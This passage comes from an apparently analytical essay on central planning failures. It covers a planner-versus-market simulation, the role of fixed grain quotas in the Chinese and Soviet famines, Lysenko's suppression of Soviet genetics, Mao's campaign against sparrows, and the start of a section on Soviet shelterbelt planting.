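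The planner won every time, with an average score of 0.10 over the first ten economies, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market (lower is better). Five further economies gave almost the same result. The planner also won under all 25 ways of weighting the harms. A search for conditions that would make it lose to the meta-market found none, though the search ran only 18 steps for each of five types of economy.

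Fernández Salguero warns that the design favors the planner. The program assigns firms to industries at random and does not let new firms enter, so on average about 59 of the 150 industries have no firm. In the economy he examined, 61 had none. A real shortage would raise prices and attract producers, but in the program it continues. The planner also knows which inputs every industry needs, while the firms produce without buying inputs from one another. The program fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

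The simulation's planner is a single algorithm, and the regions have no budgets and no power to refuse a target. Despite the paper's title, this does not test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies make decisions and coordinate. The present results mostly reflect the advantages Fernández Salguero lists. He proposes a fairer contest in which both sides have the same technology, firms can enter new industries, and an independent team designs some of the tests.

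A separate experiment tested whether penalties could stop people from exaggerating their needs, as Soviet factories did. A simulated auditor caught 91 percent of the exaggerations, and on average liars ended up worse off than if everyone had told the truth. But the auditor started with its own fairly accurate estimate of each person's needs, which nobody could corrupt. Gosplan rarely had such an independent source.

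## Fixed grain quotas and famine

Soviet planners sometimes overestimated what a factory could make, which left its customers short of machines. The same mistake did more harm in China during the Great Leap Forward, when planners overestimated harvests and the state took grain that farmers needed to stay alive. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

### How the villages lost their protection

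A farming family that expects a bad year can store grain, buy food or move away. The Great Leap Forward took away all three options. *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019) reports that by the end of 1958 China had 24,000 people's communes, which harvested and stored the grain. The state banned private stores of grain, ran campaigns against people who hid it, and nearly abolished private trade in food. The communal kitchens drew on the commune's depot, and villagers could not legally move to a district that had more food.

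*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that survivors remembered large meals in these kitchens until the food suddenly ran out. People then scavenged, or illegally ate unripe crops, which reduced the next harvest.

The state set grain quotas at the beginning of the year but collected the grain around November. Officials based the quotas on past harvests, usually using figures at least two years old because verifying a harvest often took more than a year. Local leaders had to deliver the full quota even if that left too little food. Some did so because they believed the government would send grain back, as it had in earlier shortages.

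The government fixed quotas in advance because village leaders misreported their harvests, understating them to keep more grain or overstating them to win promotion. They had less reason to lie if the quota did not depend on that year's report. But this also meant the government could not respond when a village truthfully reported a bad harvest.

### A worked example

Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 30 units of grain. Planners expect harvests of 300 and 150 units, so they set quotas of 220 and 70 to leave 80 in each region. Both harvests then fall a fifth short of the forecast.

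| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 220 | 70 |
| Expected remainder | 80 | 80 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 120 |
| Actual remainder | 20 | 50 |

The two regions together keep 70 units and need only 60. Yet Region A, which grew twice as much grain as Region B, has a third less than it needs. Ten units from Region B would cover the shortfall, but nobody may trade or move.

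The state's share is fixed, so the whole loss comes out of the farmers' share. If the harvest falls by a fraction s, then

grain left = 80 − s × expected harvest

Region A goes hungry if its harvest falls by more than a sixth (about 17 percent), while Region B can lose a third before going hungry. China's grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959.

Fixed quotas can cause famine even when the harvest does not fall. If two regions normally grow 240 and 120 units, but local leaders have exaggerated past harvests by a quarter, the planners will expect 300 and 150 and take as much grain as if those harvests were real.

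Region A, the productive region, starves because the quotas do not change with the harvest and because they take a larger share of its expected harvest (73 percent) than of Region B's (47 percent). If the planners had raised the same total by setting both quotas at the same percentage of each region's expected harvest, Region A would have kept about 47 units and Region B about 23, so the poorer region would have starved. If they had applied the original percentages to the actual harvest, each region would have kept 64 units, but the state would have collected 232 units instead of 290.

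### The evidence from China's provinces

Meng and colleagues looked for this pattern in 19 of China's 24 provinces, which had 77 percent of the population and about 87 percent of the famine deaths. They first checked whether the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day. This was almost three times the 804 calories, averaged over all ages, that the researchers estimate were needed to prevent high mortality.

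That minimum is debatable, because it allows a grown man only 900 calories a day, which few men could live on for long. But the average was also above the 1,871 calories that the study considers enough for heavy labor and healthy children. To lower the average to 804, the state would have had to take 73 percent of the harvest, three times the share it reported.

Some places must therefore have had far less than the average. Kasahara and Li report that the death rate in Jiangsu province rose from 9.4 per thousand in 1958 to 18.4 in 1960. In neighboring Anhui it rose from 12.3 to 68.6.

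To find out which places suffered most, Meng and colleagues needed unfalsified output figures. They used data from the years before and after the Great Leap Forward to model how a province's grain output depended on its temperature, rainfall, land and rural population. The model accounted for 93 percent of the variation in output, and they used it to estimate what each province would have grown during the famine. These estimates are too high if the Great Leap Forward made farming less efficient. The error would matter most if the productive provinces had pursued its policies most zealously, but those provinces seem to have been less zealous than the others on several measures, such as the share of people eating in communal dining halls.

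In ordinary years, death rates had no clear relation to how much grain a province grew per person, but during the famine they were higher where production was higher. A simple crop failure would probably have done the most harm where people grew the least. The relationship was strongest for deaths in 1960 and disappeared in 1961, after the government had begun to respond. Since officials may have falsified death records too, Meng and colleagues also used the 1990 census to count survivors in 511 counties. Fewer people born around the time of the famine had survived in counties with good conditions for growing grain, even within the same province.

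The next step was to estimate how many deaths the quotas had caused. Meng and colleagues reconstructed the planners' expectations by taking the harvest of two years earlier and assuming that output had kept growing at its recent average rate, g:

expected output = (1 + g)² × output two years earlier

Death rates stayed roughly level when a harvest met or exceeded this figure, and rose when it fell short. The study compares the deaths predicted from the actual shortfalls with those predicted had there been none, and attributes 43 percent of the famine deaths to inflexible quotas. This share drops to 32 percent after adjusting for political zeal, and returns to 43 percent after also adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year.

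The range of 32 to 43 percent reflects only these adjustments, so the real uncertainty is wider. The estimate also combines the harm from taking too much grain with the harm from sending relief too late. The evidence for unequal distribution is stronger. The average shortfall was about 15 kilograms per person, and the model predicts almost no extra deaths if every province had fallen short by that amount.

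### Other causes

Chinese officials blamed the famine on the weather and dishonest local leaders. Later researchers have also blamed the transfer of farm workers to industry, the priority given to feeding cities, and wasted food in the communal kitchens. The campaign to kill sparrows, which eat insects as well as grain, may also have damaged the crops.

Kasahara and Li compared several causes using county records, which let them account for lasting differences between places that the provincial study could not separate out. For each cause, they estimated how many fewer people would have died in 1960 if that cause alone had been the same in 1959 as in 1957.

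| Factor held at its 1957 level | Reduction in famine deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest taken by the state | 61% |
| Grain output | 45% |
| Rules for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. A village with a poor harvest and a high quota might have survived with either a better harvest or a lower quota. The 27 percent for the quota rules is a little below Meng and colleagues' range, but the two methods differ enough that this counts as rough agreement.

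The state took 46 million tons of grain in 1957 and 64 million in 1959. Over the same period it raised its grain exports from 1.9 to 4.1 million tons to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment. Kasahara and Li found that exports did more harm in counties that were far from a railway or had few party members, probably because provincial officials could not easily check whether people there were short of food. They also estimate that the government could have prevented 6 percent of the deaths without cutting exports, by exempting the hungriest fifth of counties from supplying export grain and taking more from the rest.

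Ambition may have led some provincial leaders to take more grain than others did. The party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members, who had more to gain from impressing Mao. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that provinces run by alternate members handed over about 3 percent more of their grain than those run by full members, and that political rank could explain about 16 percent of the excess death rate. Meng and colleagues consider this finding compatible with theirs.

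The 16 percent figure is no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*, which published it, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors might make the core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) had already returned to the question by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups. The difference in grain collection between these leaders was three times as large as the average difference. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but it gives no new estimate of the deaths. The warning also slightly affects the work of Meng and colleagues, who took one of their measures of political zeal from Kung and Chen, but their first estimate of 43 percent did not use that measure.

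### Why the death toll is uncertain

Meng and colleagues cite Ansley Coale's estimate of 16.5 million deaths, Judith Banister's of 30 million and Frank Dikötter's of 45 million. Nobody counted famine deaths, and the government played down the number, so researchers estimate total deaths and subtract the number of people who would have died anyway.

Both figures are uncertain. Many deaths went unregistered, especially those of babies who were born and died between censuses, so researchers have to estimate how many to add to the official records. They also disagree about the normal death rate. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand people a year lowers the three-year total by about 2 million. Dikötter based his higher figure partly on party archives, which recorded more deaths than the published statistics. The 30 to 33 million births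 that couples lost or postponed should not be counted in any of these totals.

### What the Chinese leaders knew

The leaders caused some of their own ignorance. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated later harvests. About seven men on the party's Standing Committee made nearly all grain decisions, and Mao reduced their meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

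At a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. He is the only top leader known to have done so. Many of his colleagues did not believe that harvests had fallen, or blamed any problem on lax enforcement of collective farming. Because the other leaders did not believe Peng, they did not correct the error he had reported. That autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than the year before, and the worst months of the famine followed in early 1960.

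The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when it let families cook for themselves again and grow sweet potatoes for their own use. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. Some of those reserves were meant for natural disasters, so the leaders could have fed people sooner if they had accepted that there was a famine.

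The leaders probably did not want these deaths. The famine was worst in the countryside, where the party had most of its support, and it reached the home provinces of top leaders. But they were at least reckless, since they increased exports while refusing to investigate a warning from their own defense minister. Mao had also told party members in 1957 not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government.

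### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

Estimates of the deaths in the Soviet famine range from 5 to 10.8 million. The harvest fell in 1931. Reports of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower its demands for grain, and hungry peasants ate the grain they needed for seed. The 1932 harvest was even smaller, though Naumenko notes in *Stalin's Famine* that it was almost twice as large as the 1921 harvest and about the same as the 1936 harvest, which was not followed by mass starvation.

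*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates how much food Ukraine had. Official harvest figures were exaggerated, so the paper divides the grain the state collected by the state's share of each harvest, which a secret Gosplan report had recorded. By this calculation, the harvest fell from 16.8 million tons in 1931 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state reduced its collections from 7.3 to 4.2 million tons, so the quotas were not completely rigid, but it still took almost half the crop.

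The state's grain collections left rural Ukrainians with about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, less than the 0.78 kilograms they needed under official Soviet guidelines. If the state had taken grain only to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone would have had 0.79 kilograms. The other Soviet republics had grown about a kilogram per person and did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid famine.

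The Soviet guidelines are for people doing hard physical work and are much higher than the minimum that Meng and colleagues used for China. By the Chinese study's conversion, half a kilogram of grain provides about 1,800 calories, more than twice that minimum. Either the minimum is too low, or food was very unequally distributed within rural Ukraine as well.

Ukraine had about a fifth of the Soviet population but around 40 percent of the famine deaths. One possible reason is that many Ukrainians lived in grain-growing areas, where the state took the most. To test this, Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces with similar growing conditions and a similar share of people in towns, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates in 1933. They estimated that a province with only Ukrainians would have 51 more deaths per thousand people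 than one with none. The normal death rate was 21 per thousand. The size of the harvest made no consistent difference.

The same pattern appears among districts within a province, and in Russia and Belarus when Ukraine is left out. It does not appear for other ethnic minorities or in the famine of 1892 under the tsars, so Ukrainian farming customs do not easily explain it. Grain collection accounts for about half of the effect. The state took a share of the harvest that was 18 percentage points higher from a province where everyone was Ukrainian than from one with an equal harvest and no Ukrainians.

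Markevich and colleagues estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. The exact figure is uncertain because no records list famine deaths by ethnicity, so they had to infer victims' ethnicity from where the deaths occurred. Their model also puts famine deaths in Ukraine at only about 1.5 million, while demographers estimate 2.6 to 3.9 million. The evidence that policy was harsher toward Ukrainians is stronger than the evidence about how many deaths this caused.

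### Whether Stalin intended the deaths

The historian Robert Conquest argued that Stalin organized the famine as deliberate genocide against Ukrainians, a thesis that *Starving the Ukraine*, in the London Review of Books, called controversial. Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, historians of Soviet agriculture, concluded that the leaders had caused the famine by bad policy but that it was "unexpected and undesirable" (quoted in FREE Policy Briefs). They pointed out that the government lowered its grain demands and returned some grain to the peasants.

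The economist Michael Ellman thought that Stalin had consciously starved the peasants. In *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) replied that Stalin's policies were "ruthless and brutal" but that Ellman's view had no serious grounds. Ellman answered with further evidence of what Stalin had said and done during the famine.

No known document contains an order to starve Ukrainians, so the argument about intent depends on how the leaders behaved once they knew people were starving. Leaders who were merely ignorant should relent when they find out. Indifferent leaders will keep taking grain as long as they have another use for it, and malicious ones will also hurt people when they gain nothing by it.

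In January 1933, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. The order brought in no grain and would have had little purpose unless the leaders knew that people were trying to escape. Officials also seized other food from villages that had missed their grain quotas and cut off their supplies of manufactured goods. In May, when deaths were at their peak, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

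It is harder to tell indifference from malice. Stalin may have believed that the peasants were hiding grain and that punishment would make them hand it over. He may have closed the borders to keep starving people out of the cities. Distrust could also explain part of the ethnic bias, if the leaders were especially unwilling to believe Ukrainians who said they had nothing left. The grain targets published in 1928 were already harsher on Ukrainian areas, but they would not have caused starvation if harvests had been as large as the plan assumed. Markevich and colleagues therefore do not say when the leaders decided to let Ukrainians die, but hold them responsible regardless of the date. Naumenko adds that the statistics cannot show how much of the bias came from Stalin and how much from local officials.

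These distinctions matter for what could have prevented the deaths. Accurate and timely harvest figures might have saved many people in China in 1959 if the leaders had believed them. They would have done much less for Ukraine in early 1933, where people needed someone who could make Stalin stop. In August 1932 Stalin had told a deputy that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". The head of the Ukrainian party was better placed to object than the district committees, but Gregory and Harrison report that, unlike other regional secretaries, he did not fight for lower targets. They cite him as a rare senior Soviet official who put the whole state's interests ahead of his region's.

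## Political leaders overruling biologists

Party leaders in Moscow and Beijing ruled on questions of biology that experiments could have settled. Stalin decided that living things pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, and Mao decided that killing sparrows would increase the harvest. Biologists in both countries had advised against acting on these beliefs. Mao gave up his belief about sparrows after about four years, but Soviet geneticists could not work freely until after 1964.

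### Lysenko's two claims

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, began at a breeding station in Azerbaijan, where he studied how cold affects crops. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold period to flower, but a harsh winter can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds and sowing them in spring, a technique he called vernalization.

Chilled seeds do grow into plants that ripen sooner, sometimes soon enough for a short northern summer. But researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied chilling before Lysenko and had not found that it increased yields (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Lysenko claimed that it would increase them greatly and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false.

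The claim about yields needed field trials. In November 1929, four specialists wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising and recommended thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The government ignored them and ordered farms to start using it in 1931.

Lysenko offered the leadership a way to keep collectivization while repairing the damage it had done. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety, but he promised one in two or three. After the famine of 1932–33, the agriculture minister told Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, to give Lysenko full support, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

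A fair trial would have compared treated and untreated seed on many similar plots and used statistics to check whether chance could explain the difference. Lysenko rejected statistics. Others who tested his methods by standard procedures could not confirm his reported results. By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious, and it sometimes reduced the number of seeds that sprouted.

Suppose that chilling makes each plant yield 10 percent more but stops 15 percent of the seeds from sprouting. If the surviving plants do not spread into the gaps, the field produces 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as much as an untreated one, a loss of 6.5 percent. An agronomist who looked only at the surviving plants would report a 10 percent gain.

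Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, and covered them with new promises.

### The arrest of Vavilov

Vavilov had collected seeds in about 50 countries and became the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1929. He lost that post in 1935, and Lysenko took it in 1938. At a meeting in April 1937, Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were not supporting his work. Soon afterward, the state shot the academy's president and both of his deputies. Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. The police were killing people in every profession in those years, so Lysenko's complaints cannot explain all the deaths.

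In June 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, wrote to Prime Minister Molotov that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and trying to "give the impression of science being persecuted". Borinskaya and colleagues say this letter prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. He starved to death in prison in early 1943.

Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute, and a former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides took over his institute of plant industry. By an incomplete count, at least 10 leading researchers from the plant institute were shot or died in prison, another 12 spent many years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

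Yet these arrests did not end the scientific argument. Schools and universities went on teaching genetics, and biologists went on criticizing Lysenko until 1948.

### The 1948 session

About two million people died in another famine after the Second World War, and Stalin again needed a quick remedy. Late in 1946 he gave Lysenko seeds of branching wheat, which has several heads on one stalk. Earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed, but Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Ordinary wheat then yielded 700 to 800 kilograms, or 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions.

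In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for official measures against geneticists. He called his theory Michurinism, after Michurin, a fruit breeder who had died in 1935 and whose ideas had little to do with it. Stalin, who already believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, replied four days later that Michurin's concept was "the sole concept that is scientific".

Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the Central Committee's science section, still tried to reopen the question in April 1948, when he criticized Lysenko for suppressing other approaches. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Lysenko then complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

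Stalin also helped prepare the session that silenced the geneticists. Medvedev (2003) recounts in *Stalin och Lysenko* that Lysenko and the party leader Georgy Malenkov came to Stalin's office on the night of July 27 to get his approval for Lysenko's report. According to *August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki and not a strong source, Stalin cut a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology" because he did not think that sciences belonged to social classes, and he had Lysenko call his opponents "reactionary" instead.

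About 700 people attended the session, which opened on July 31. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics or asked for free discussion. One of them, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, did not believe that a plant could inherit characteristics without receiving chromosomes, the cell structures that carry genes, and Lysenko offered tomatoes as evidence that it could.

In his closing remarks, published in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko described grafting a variety with ordinary leaves and yellow fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit. He then sowed seeds from the red fruit of the lower plant. Most grew into plants like it, but six had ordinary leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit. He concluded that sap had carried heredity across the graft.

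Zhukovskii suspected stray pollen. Lysenko replied that a cross between these varieties would have produced red fruit in the first generation, but that is true only if the red variety was pure. If some of its plants carried a hidden gene for yellow fruit, stray pollen could have produced plants like Lysenko's. A few misplaced seeds could also have produced them, since he was collecting seed from both halves of the graft. He did not say how many plants he had grown, and he described no ungrafted plants for comparison.

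He also got a laugh by mocking one speaker, a statistician, and declared that "science is the enemy of chance". But he needed a statistical test to judge whether his six unusual tomato plants were due to chance.

The scientific arguments did not affect the outcome, because Lysenko had begun his remarks by announcing that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Anyone who still doubted his claims about the tomatoes was now contradicting the party. Three of the eight dissenters recanted immediately and four later. The eighth, the geneticist Joseph Rapoport, refused, so the party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

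### The purge and its slow end

Later that month the Academy of Sciences, a separate body from Lysenko's, condemned genetics as "reactionary" and "anti-national" in a resolution translated as *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948). The academy's president was Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, who wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". By going along with the policy, he saved more of his staff than the universities could.

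Universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official inquiry into the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people in all were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. At least three biologists killed themselves. Officials also destroyed textbooks and mutant strains that geneticists would have needed to resume their work.

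Lysenko's protection weakened before Stalin died. Stalin had learned of Lysenko's failures, and in 1952 he allowed a botanical journal to criticize Lysenko's theory of how species form. After Khrushchev came to power, Lysenko won him over with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and it remained unsafe to criticize him.

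Lysenko lost government support only in October 1964, when the party removed Khrushchev. But the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and an unspoken ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### What Lysenko cost the harvest

Borinskaya and colleagues call the effects of Lysenko's farming methods harmful but give no national figure for lost grain. A reliable figure would be hard to produce because collectivization, drought, war and grain seizures affected the same fields in the same years, and Lysenko did not run the controlled trials that could have separated the effects of his methods from the rest. He cannot reasonably be blamed for the famine of 1932–33, since farms had only just begun to use vernalization and the state's grain collections explain much more.

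Part of the loss, the better crops that breeders never developed, does not appear in harvest records. But some breeders secretly limited the damage. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, used genetic methods to develop a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, and told the 1948 session that he owed it to Michurinism. Such claims protected good work but gave Lysenko credit for it, so the leadership was even less likely to discover that his theory was useless.

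### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 Mao heard from farmers that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, together with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Sparrows do eat grain, but they also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80 percent of their chicks' diet.

The biologist Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import new birds. Zhu also described American and Australian cities that had brought in sparrows to control insects. He asked for more research before the government decided whether sparrows did more harm than good. The Soviet specialists of 1929 had made much the same request.

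According to an essay on the website China in Perspective (2015), which quotes unnamed documents, an agriculture official also consulted the ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin, who suggested protecting crops from sparrows instead of exterminating the birds. At a zoologists' congress in 1956, according to the same essay, many members would not discuss the question because Mao had already decided it, but a few defended the sparrows.

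The mass killing of sparrows began in 1958. People tore down nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they fell from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge at the Polish embassy in Beijing, which refused to let the hunters in. Crowds drummed outside for two days, and the staff cleared away the dead birds with shovels.

The number of sparrows that died is very uncertain. The usual estimate is about two billion, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers distrust this number because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate. *Eliminate Sparrows campaign*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives both 2.11 billion and a minimum of 200 million for 1958 alone.

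In 1959 insects stripped the trees in many cities. That November Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report with data on what sparrows ate and a summary of foreign research. Four months earlier Mao had rejected his defense minister's warning of famine, but he had this report circulated. In March 1960 he ordered people to stop killing sparrows and put bedbugs on the list of pests instead. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though no official record of the purchase has been found. Sparrows are now a protected species, and The World of Chinese (2017) reports that killing more than 20 is a crime.

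### How much grain and how many lives

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated the damage by comparing counties that probably had many sparrows before the campaign with counties that probably had few. Nobody had counted the birds then, so the researchers used recent sightings by birdwatchers to work out which climates and soils sparrows prefer, and scored each county by how well it matched.

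They took crop figures from county histories published in the 1990s, whose compilers had less reason to exaggerate than officials did at the time. Of the 610 counties with usable data, 421 grew rice and 495 grew wheat. In simplified form, their model is

output = the county's usual level + the national change that year + β × sparrow score

Each year's β compares how far harvests were above or below their 1957 level in counties suited to sparrows and in other counties. Before the campaign, the two groups showed no clear difference in trend. Afterwards, harvests fell further where sparrows had been more common.

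| Result | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, 1958–61 | 5.3% lower | For a county whose score is one standard deviation higher |
| Wheat, 1958–61 | 8.7% lower | Same comparison |
| Deaths in 1960 | 9.6% higher | Same comparison; 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people |
| National fall in crop output | 19.6% due to the campaign | Other assumptions give 12.7 to 25.9% |
| Deaths, 1959–61 | 1.95 million due to the campaign | 6.5% of all deaths; other assumptions give 1.8 to 6.7% |

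The first three rows describe differences between counties, so the 5.3 percent figure for rice does not measure China's national loss from the campaign. The estimate of nearly two million deaths is close to the top of its range. The lowest share in that range would mean roughly 550,000 deaths.

The state also took more grain from counties that had lost more of their crop. Frank and colleagues think planners expected bigger harvests where people had killed more sparrows. In 1960, vice premier Tan Zhenlin was still calling the campaign's success "more than clear" and saying yields were rising. Most of the extra deaths came that year. In 1961 the crop losses continued but the state eased its demands, and the extra deaths disappeared. Frank and colleagues therefore doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people without the quotas.

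Their estimates depend mainly on the assumption that, without the campaign, harvests would have changed in the same way in counties with high and low scores. That would be wrong if the high-scoring counties had carried out other Great Leap policies more zealously. The main results changed little when the researchers checked measures of those policies, such as communal dining and steel production. To get national totals, they also had to assume that losses rose in proportion to the score and that a county with a score of zero lost nothing.

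The score may be a weakness. Frank and colleagues describe the house sparrow as the dominant species, but The World of Chinese identifies the campaign's target as the Eurasian tree sparrow, a related bird with a different range. If the score was built from sightings of the wrong species, it is a poor guide to where the killed sparrows lived. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but the score could also reflect some other feature of those counties that made the famine worse. It does rise with the number of sparrows that provinces reported killing, though only loosely.

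Nor did anyone systematically record insect outbreaks, so the researchers had to infer that insects caused the losses. They used a standard model of predators and prey to check whether this was plausible:

growth in pests = (r − a × predators) × pests

If pests multiply at rate r without predators, and a measures how effectively predators catch them, the number of pests is stable when there are r/a predators. If a fifth of the predators die, the pests' growth rate rises from zero to 0.2r, and they multiply until the predators recover. In 2,000 simulations in which 1 to 20 percent of predators died, crop damage rose by as much as 40 percent. The losses in China could therefore have happened even if other birds and insects kept eating pests, but the model's numbers did not come from Chinese fields.

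The evidence about crops is stronger than the evidence about deaths. In one version of the analysis, the increase in deaths in 1960 was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only counties with complete records. In both versions, though, counties with above-average scores had clearly higher death rates. It is reasonable to conclude that the campaign made the famine worse, but the figure of two million deaths is uncertain.

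### Why one error lasted longer

The Soviet government supported Lysenko for 33 years after it ordered farms to use vernalization, and its ban on genetics lasted about 16 years. Mao's policy on sparrows lasted a little over four years, and people killed the birds en masse for only two of them.

One reason is that the harm was easier to see in China, where city dwellers saw bare trees a year after the killing began. Soviet farmers couldn't tell how much more wheat better seed would have produced, and when a promised crop failed, Lysenko could blame the weather or sabotage and promise another.

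Lysenko also had a personal interest in preventing further debate. He controlled institutes and jobs, and his supporters would have lost their positions if he had been proved wrong. Shergalin (2015), writing in a Russian ornithology journal, says the sparrow campaign had its own Vavilovs and Lysenkos, but no comparable institution depended on the belief that sparrows were harmful. Chinese zoologists were afraid to speak, but enough of them still had their posts in 1959 to supply the evidence for Zhang's report.

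It was also easy for Mao to change his mind. He replaced one pest with another and kept the campaign going. Stalin would have had to give up a theory he believed in and admit that the state had destroyed its best plant scientists for opposing that theory.

Scientists needed access to the leader, but access was not enough. Zhang and Zhdanov were both party officials who took scientists' objections to the top leadership, and only Zhang succeeded. Two cases are too few to show which of the differences between them mattered most. The quick reversal also did not prevent the damage, since by March 1960 sparrows had nearly disappeared from much of China and the worst of the famine had begun.

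### Whether the bomb protected physics

Party ideologists also attacked quantum mechanics and relativity as "idealist" and planned a session to condemn them like the one on biology, but it never took place. A common explanation is that Stalin needed nuclear weapons, and a bomb based on bad physics would not explode, so his physicists had to be competent as well as loyal.

The evidence for this is thin. Borinskaya and colleagues say in a single sentence that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the session, and they cite no document to support it. Even if they are right, the research's military importance did not mean it had been clearly tested. The Soviet Union did not explode its first bomb until August 1949, so if the leaders dropped the session before then, they were protecting physicists because of what they hoped the research would produce, before they had seen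 it work.

Military projects did not always face a strict test, as the money spent on steam-powered bombers shows. Some farming claims could be tested as clearly as a bomb, by measuring whether a field yielded 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Lysenko survived because Stalin accepted his excuses. Stalin might have accepted a physicist's excuses too if he had not known that the Americans had already built a bomb.

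The success of genetics abroad did not protect it in the Soviet Union. American farmers were already growing hybrid corn that geneticists had helped to develop, but Lysenko told the 1948 session that genetics was useless and that Americans therefore did not use it in farming. He could not have dismissed physics in the same way after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Soviet physicists were also hard to replace during an arms race, which would have given them bargaining power even if their work had been difficult to test.

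There is better evidence that the physicists had influence once they had succeeded. Leaders of the nuclear and space programs signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko. Over the next two years, while criticizing him was still dangerous, physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences opened laboratories for geneticists.

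## Irreversible damage from remaking land and water

Soviet geneticists could reopen their laboratories once the party allowed it, but some damage to land and water outlasted the policies that caused it. From 1948 the Soviet government planted trees across its southern plains to block the wind, which wasted labor but did little lasting harm. In 1954 it began plowing up the grasslands of Russia and Kazakhstan, and the plowing stripped some districts of much of their topsoil. Over several decades it also diverted two rivers to irrigate cotton, and this dried up most of the Aral Sea.

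### Trees against the desert wind

Hot, dry winds from the deserts of Central Asia often ruined crops on the steppe, the mostly treeless plain of southern Russia and Ukraine. In October 1948, two years after a severe drought, the Soviet government adopted a plan to plant shelterbelts, strips of trees that would slow the wind, reduce evaporation and hold snow on the fields until it melted into the soil.

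The American forester Raphael Zon described the details soon afterward in *The Volga valley authority*. The forestry ministry was to plant eight large belts of trees, totaling more than 5,300 kilometers, by 1965. Farms and ministries were to plant 5.7 million hectares of smaller belts around fields and orchards, and farms were to dig 44,230 ponds and reservoirs. Zon admired the plan's scale and thought the problem had to be "attacked as a whole".

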